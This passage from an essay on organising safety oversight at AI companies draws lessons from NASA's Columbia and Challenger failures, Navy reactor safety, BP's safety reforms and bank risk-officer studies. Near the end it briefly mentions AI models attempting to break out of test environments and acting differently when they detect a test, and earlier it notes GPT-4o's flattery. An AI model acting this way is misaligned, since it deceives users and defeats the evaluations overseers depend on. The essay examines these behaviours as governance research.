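| Notes of the launch decision | Reviewers agree and give reasons | Reviewers list the fixes they checked | Reviewers' doubts are missing or unanswered |
| Later pay, promotions and departures | No objectors to compare | People who raised flaws do as well as their peers | People who raised flaws do worse or leave sooner |
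| Investigations after incidents | Nobody had noticed the flaw | Someone had fixed a related flaw, but incompletely | Someone knew before launch and did not say so, or gave up |

No single record is enough to show whether integrated safety staff can still object to a release. The log of objections won't include people who never spoke up, so an investigator may have to ask staff what they noticed and why they kept it to themselves. The career records need to cover several years and many cases, because one missed promotion could have many causes.

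Outsiders rarely get even the finished safety report on time. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a frontier model, and published the report on its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool. Developers have understandable reasons to keep more sensitive records private, since drafts may describe how to misuse a model and promotion files contain personal information. An auditor could read these records in confidence and publish only totals, such as how many serious concerns staff raised before each launch and how many the company resolved by launch day.

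Staff could also be reluctant to use such a log. After an accident, a lawyer suing the company would look for entries in which engineers had warned of the danger, so managers may encourage staff to raise doubts by phone instead. The GPT-4o testers' remark that the model felt slightly off is the kind of doubt people tend to mention aloud without writing it down.

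## What spaceflight, oil and banking show about independent safety and risk functions

No frontier developer has run a separate safety group long enough, or openly enough, to show whether such groups prevent disasters. NASA, oil companies and banks have had similar groups for decades, and outsiders have studied some of them closely. Most of the evidence favors keeping such groups independent. But NASA already had a separate safety office when it lost its second space shuttle, and three sociologists concluded that appointing risk officers led banks to take more risk.

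### The safety office NASA already had

On January 16, 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Their managers, who had come to think of foam strikes as a maintenance problem, refused. The engineers then had to prove without those pictures that the shuttle was in danger. On February 1 the damaged wing failed as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

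NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, which is close to saying that safety was everyone's job. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that this claim "did not reflect reality". Engineers' worried emails never reached the managers running the mission, and the safety staff who attended the main meetings said very little.

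NASA had tried to fix this after the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. A presidential commission recommended a safety office independent of NASA's programs, with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created a headquarters office that summer, but its head could only set policy and give advice. The safety staff at the space centers still got most of their money from the programs they checked. Congress's auditors complained about this in 1990, but NASA didn't change the funding.

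By 2003 the shuttle program was in effect buying safety work from the space centers, so the program's budget affected how much safety work it got. One official in Houston ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters and also advised the shuttle's manager on safety, so the review partly covered the official's own work. An AI company could easily repeat NASA's mistake if its head of safety reported to the chief executive but the research organization controlled the safety team's computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team had much the same problem.

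As supporters of integration would expect, the investigators also found that the specialists in system safety, who study how hazards in different parts of a machine can combine, worked apart from the main engineering staff and had little effect on the shuttle's design. Safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses, so in meetings they could either approve the program engineers' work or argue with people who nearly always knew more. NASA's safety staff depended on the program for money and were also too far from its engineering to challenge it well. Separate funding alone would have fixed only the first problem.

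### Engineers who own the rules

The investigators preferred the way the US Navy ran its nuclear ships, which had accumulated more than 5,500 years of reactor operation without a reactor accident. Central engineering authorities controlled the technical requirements, and program managers needed their approval for any exception. These engineers were not responsible for program schedules or budgets. The head of the reactor program served for at least eight years. Navy leaders also encouraged dissent, and if nobody disagreed with a plan, management had to examine it critically itself.

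NASA's shuttle program granted its own exceptions to safety requirements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 items on NASA's list of hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. The program had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

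The investigators therefore wanted an independent technical authority that would write the standards, grant or refuse every waiver, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly. At an AI company, a similar group might set a maximum success rate for known jailbreaks. The builders would do most of the work to meet that limit, but only the separate group could grant an exception.

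The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that such an authority prevents accidents. The investigators cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Rockets launched under this system failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones. But the two groups flew different rockets and payloads, and military customers could often afford more testing, so the independent checks probably explain only part of the gap. The Navy also had stable budgets and constant training. It had taught more than 5,000 people in its reactor program about the Challenger accident, while NASA did not use its own accidents to train new engineers in this way.

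### How a technical authority can decay

NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority, in which senior engineers called technical warrant holders each made the decisions in a particular technical area. They had their own budgets and managers, which protected them from budget and schedule pressure. But they relied on information from "trusted agents", engineers who also worked on NASA's projects and did not have this protection.

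Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety at MIT, and several colleagues built a computer model of how this authority might develop (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005, *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*). They linked nine smaller models of matters such as launch pressure, staffing and the aging of the shuttles. They then ran the combined model 200 times, randomly varying their assumptions about the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction.

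In more than 75 percent of the runs, the authority quickly became effective and kept risk low for a long time. Its effectiveness still declined slowly, because years without an accident made safety look like a solved problem and managers moved money elsewhere. In the other runs, the authority started with too little money, staff or support, and its effectiveness rose and then collapsed. Unsolved problems piled up, and the overworked staff investigated each one less thoroughly. Their fixes became less effective, which led to more incidents and still more work. By the time accidents persuaded NASA to spend more on safety, the warrant holders had lost credibility, and staff were issuing large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

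Dulac and colleagues also looked for early indicators of collapse. A growing number of waivers was a poor indicator, because it became obvious only when risk was already rising fast. The number of problems waiting for investigation gave earlier warning. Another promising indicator was whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since employees know which jobs carry prestige. An AI company could likewise check whether its strongest researchers apply to join the safety group and how long they stay.

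The 75 percent figure is the share of the model's runs that succeeded, not the chance that a technical authority will work in practice. The researchers wrote the model's equations themselves, partly from NASA's plans for the authority, and NASA paid for some of the research. The model covers about 83 years, and in one successful run a serious accident or incident still occurs after about 70 years. The simulation is most useful for showing how a separate group could fail even when nobody sets out to weaken it.

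NASA soon replaced the warrant system with one that gave technical authority to chief engineers and safety officials outside the programs' chain of command. The shuttle made 22 flights after Columbia without losing a crew before it retired in 2011, but that record can't show whether the changes made it safer. NASA had lost two orbiters in the first 113 shuttle flights, and even at that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 68 percent.

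### BP before and after Deepwater Horizon

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who has studied several oil industry disasters, thinks companies waste effort on campaigns to make workers care more about safety. In *Why 'safety cultures' don't work*, he draws a comparison with drivers, many of whom ignored the statistics on seatbelts until the law required them to wear one. They grumbled, then got used to it, and eventually came to think seatbelts were sensible. Hopkins argues that companies should likewise change what people do, and that leaders can do this through reporting lines, measurements and bonuses. Process Safety Training's *Organising for Safety* summarises his book, whose subtitle, "How Structure Creates Culture", states the theory.

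BP is his best-known example. According to *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, by Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, BP was one of the most decentralized large oil companies before 2010. Its engineers answered to local managers who were also responsible for production and costs. If an engineer proposed a safer practice, the manager could weigh it against the cost and reject it before any senior engineer heard the argument. The safety experts at headquarters wrote guidelines but did not check how local staff applied them.

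BP appointed a safety chief after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. Five years later, the blowout at the Macondo well destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 more. BP's next chief executive, Bob Dudley, appointed another safety chief, Mark Bly. A spokesman said Bly would have more power than earlier safety chiefs because his representatives in each business unit could intervene when they thought practices fell below BP's standards (Claims Journal, *BP to Restructure, Create New Safety Unit*, 2010).

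BP's press release *Dudley Sets Up New Safety and Risk Unit* (2010) described a central function with its own experts embedded in operating units, including refineries and exploration projects. They would apply common standards and could intervene in any of BP's technical activities. Bly would report directly to Dudley. This structure is similar to having AI safety staff work inside a team but answer to a separate group. BP's structure also addresses the weakness of NASA's headquarters office, which had little authority over the space centers.

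About four years after the accident, Hopkins wrote that BP's "voices of safety" had become powerful and that its boardroom heard them clearly. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. BP's annual reports show that its most serious process safety events, such as large leaks of oil or gas, fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. But BP was also selling refineries and oil fields in those years, so it had fewer places where a leak could happen. It had also begun reviewing its bonuses and its use of contractors. Hopkins himself noted that companies "are often very good in the years following an accident", and a recent disaster gives a company good reason to be careful for a while, however it is organized.

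### Two plants with a broken pump

Monteiro and colleagues describe in more detail what can go wrong without central control. In 2016 and 2017 they studied an oil and gas company that left most major safety decisions to its local units. Two of its production plants each had one pump out of service in a safety system that pumped fluid in an emergency. The company required a risk analysis for any change that made a system less reliable.

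The first plant had two pumps and needed one. When it lost a pump, its staff recognized that they had no backup, analyzed the risk and paid for a temporary replacement system. The second plant had three pumps and needed two. When it lost a pump, its staff reasoned that nothing had changed because the other two could still do the job. They filled in the forms, did no risk analysis and ran the plant for almost two months without extra protection. An outside regulator discovered the difference and shut the second plant down until it dealt with the problem.

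Suppose that each pump independently has a 5 percent chance of failing when someone needs it. The chance that the system can't deliver its full flow is then:

| Plant | All pumps available | One pump out of service |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps, needs one | 0.25% | 5% |
| Three pumps, needs two | 0.7% | 9.8% |

On these numbers, the plant whose staff saw no change was about twice as likely as the other plant to lose full protection. The staff were close to the equipment and understood it, but they had asked whether the situation met the definition of a "change" instead of whether it was more dangerous. A specialist from outside the plant might have noticed this quickly.

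Local staff could also get around the experts. Two departments had safety specialists, and staff who disliked one specialist's advice sometimes asked a specialist in the other department. In another case, the company's engineers tightened a standard for handling gas during work on wells. Local managers didn't have enough equipment to comply, and they could approve their own exceptions. The work ended in an accident that severely injured two operators.

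When the company tried to centralize safety, it kept local safety managers reporting to local bosses, with only an advisory link to headquarters. At about the same time, it reorganized human resources and made the local HR managers report to headquarters, so it evidently could have done the same for safety.

All this supports Hopkins's theory, but less strongly than a comparison with a centralized company would. The researchers, who included Hopkins, chose the company because it was decentralized. A centralized company might have had different accidents, for instance because a distant expert misunderstood a local problem or took too long to answer. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that centralizing decisions can overload senior managers and slow their responses.

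### Strong risk functions at banks

Banking offers better statistics, because many similar companies went through the same crisis in 2007 and 2008. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 of the largest American bank holding companies, which held 78 percent of the country's banking assets. It used their public filings to build an index of how strong each bank's risk management was, based on whether the bank had an officer in charge of all its risks, how important that officer was in the company, and how well the directors supervised risk.

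Their main outcome was tail risk, the danger of very large losses. They measured it as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). Banks with a stronger risk function in 2005 and 2006 had less tail risk in the two crisis years, fewer bad loans, and higher profits and share returns. Between 1995 and 2010, a stronger risk function in one year was also followed by lower tail risk the next year.

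The effect may have been large. Ellul and Yerramilli's 2010 draft covered 74 banks, and an automated summary of it, *Stronger Risk Controls Lower Risk*, lists a fall in tail risk of 0.62 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the index. If tail risk followed a bell curve, an otherwise average bank one standard deviation higher on the index would have had less tail risk than about 73 percent of banks. The summary is a weak source for an exact number, and the estimate may have changed in later versions of the draft. *Chronicles of Risk Management Practices in EU Banks*, a later study of listed banks in 12 countries from 2000 to 2016, found an effect in the same direction.

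It is harder to show that strong risk functions caused the safer results. A cautious bank might avoid dangerous investments and also hire a powerful risk officer, in which case it would have been safe without the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this explanation. Banks that had high tail risk during Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next eleven years, apparently because they kept their taste for risk despite the bad experience.

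Ellul and Yerramilli tried to remove this problem by comparing each bank with itself in different years, which removes the effect of any trait that never changes. The link between a stronger risk function and lower tail risk remained. But a bank's attitude can change, for example when a new chief executive sells risky investments and also promotes the risk officer. They concluded from further tests that such changes could not explain the whole result, but conceded that the two explanations are very difficult to separate. Ellul later wrote in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015) that a strong risk function is effective when it fits the bank's business model and culture. So a reckless company might gain less from copying a careful company's organization chart.

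### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) used 2006 data on 372 American banks to study whether who the risk officer reported to was related to the banks' performance from July 2007 to December 2008. They measured performance by share returns and return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' money). Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better than the rest, and those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse. Both differences were statistically significant, which means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but not that the differences were large.

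This is the most direct evidence from any of these fields about reporting lines. It suggests a weakness in how AI companies are organized, since even a powerful head of safety there usually answers to the chief executive or someone lower. BP's reformed safety function also reported no higher than the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues argued that a chief executive's interest in growth conflicts with a risk officer's interest in caution. The conflict may not matter much in good years, when growth is profitable.

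However, a separate risk officer was not enough to protect a bank. Most of the other features Aebi and colleagues examined, including a seat for the risk officer on the executive board and a separate risk committee, had no clear connection with performance in the crisis. Banks with more independent boards did no better, and by some measures did worse. One explanation is that directors pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. A line to the board will help an AI company's head of safety only if the directors want to hear about danger. As in the other study, cautious banks may have been the ones that chose the stricter reporting line.

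### When risk officers bring more risk

Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control*. They studied large American banks over a period that included the crisis and the years before it. Banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the newer, more complicated derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan, and some of them caused enormous losses in the crisis. Regulators had hoped that risk officers would make banks more careful.

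Part of their explanation is that the new chief risk officers had a more ambitious idea of the job than older risk managers, who mostly tried to reduce a bank's exposure to losses. The new officers aimed to help the bank earn as much as possible for the risk it took, which made them more useful to a chief executive and raised their own standing. They also had mathematical models that seemed to show exactly how much risk a new derivative carried, so they could recommend it with confidence.

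Suppose, for example, that a derivative earns a bank $10 million a year but has a 2 percent chance each year of losing $1 billion. On average, the bank loses $10 million a year on it. But the chance of going ten years without the big loss is 82 percent, so a risk officer who relies on ten years of data will probably see only a steady profit. If the bank wants the highest return for each dollar of measured risk, the risk officer may recommend buying more.

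Pernell, Jung and Dobbin also argued that once a bank had appointed an expert to look after risk, its traders felt less need to restrain themselves. They saw this as an organizational version of moral licensing, an effect psychologists have found in which people who have just done something good sometimes feel freer to behave badly. This is Deming's worry about two inspectors who rely on each other, and in the banks the second inspector, the risk expert, also had reasons to approve.

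The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin asked whether a bank had a chief risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong the whole risk function was. A bank that appointed a risk officer to please its regulators, but gave that person no real power, would count as having one and still score low on the index. Licensing would probably do the most damage at such a bank, because the traders would take less care and the officer couldn't stop them. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a bank that holds more derivatives doesn't always have more tail risk, because it can use them to protect itself against losses.

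Cause and effect are uncertain here too, but the bias may run the other way. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk functions. A bank that planned to trade more derivatives would have had good reason to hire a risk officer first, and would then have bought the derivatives whatever the officer thought. So even if the hire came first, that doesn't show that it led to the extra trading.

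At an AI company, a weak safety group may be worse than none, because executives may feel entitled to move faster once they have appointed a head of safety. A head of safety with real influence could also become a danger, because someone who earned a place in launch meetings by finding ways to approve launches may come to see that as the job.

### What carries over to AI companies

AI safety staff often first have to argue about whether a result is a problem, as with the flattery in GPT-4o. By contrast, everyone at NASA agreed that the loss of a crew was a disaster, and a bank's losses eventually appear in its accounts.

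Even at NASA, where engineers and managers agreed about the worst outcome, they disagreed about whether a foam strike was evidence of danger. Partly for this reason, the investigators wanted an independent authority to decide what counted as an anomaly. An AI company could give its safety group the authority to decide, before the results come in, which tests matter and what score will delay a launch. That might be more valuable than a vote in the launch meeting. The group would have to be very good, because there are no agreed engineering standards for a safe model like those the Navy has for a submarine.

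Hopkins thinks oil companies should learn from air traffic controllers, who almost never see a collision but track every time two planes get too close. Drilling has similar warning signs. A month before the Macondo blowout, the crew temporarily lost control of the well and took about half an hour to notice. Hopkins complained that the industry did not count and study such events seriously enough. AI developers could count how often a model tries to break out of a test environment, and OpenAI has published some figures of this kind. Unlike an oil well, though, a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

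Outside regulators also helped in some of these cases. One found the plant with the missing pump, and Hopkins believes that regulators need experts who can match the best people in the industry. Banks had supervisors too, but they did not prevent the crisis. NASA, by contrast, had no outside regulator that could refuse a shuttle launch. Outside reviewers told it for years that its safety staff lacked independence, but it could ignore them. NASA's experience is especially relevant to American AI developers because their recent commitments to the White House are voluntary.

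The banking results need particular care to interpret because they mostly measure harm to the bank. A risk officer who prevents a large loss saves the shareholders' money, so even selfish shareholders have a reason to listen. But a harmful chatbot mostly hurts people outside the company. An AI company could copy a successful bank's risk function exactly and get one that is good at protecting the company from lawsuits and bad publicity but not necessarily at protecting the public.

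AI companies also move much faster. A submarine may serve for thirty years under requirements that change slowly, and the shuttle flew only a few times a year. If a company releases a model every six weeks and its safety group must approve every exception, requests may arrive faster than the group can study them. That kind of backlog was part of the collapse in the simulation of NASA's authority. A developer that creates a separate group would need to hire enough people to keep up with its releases, or slow the releases to a pace the group can handle.
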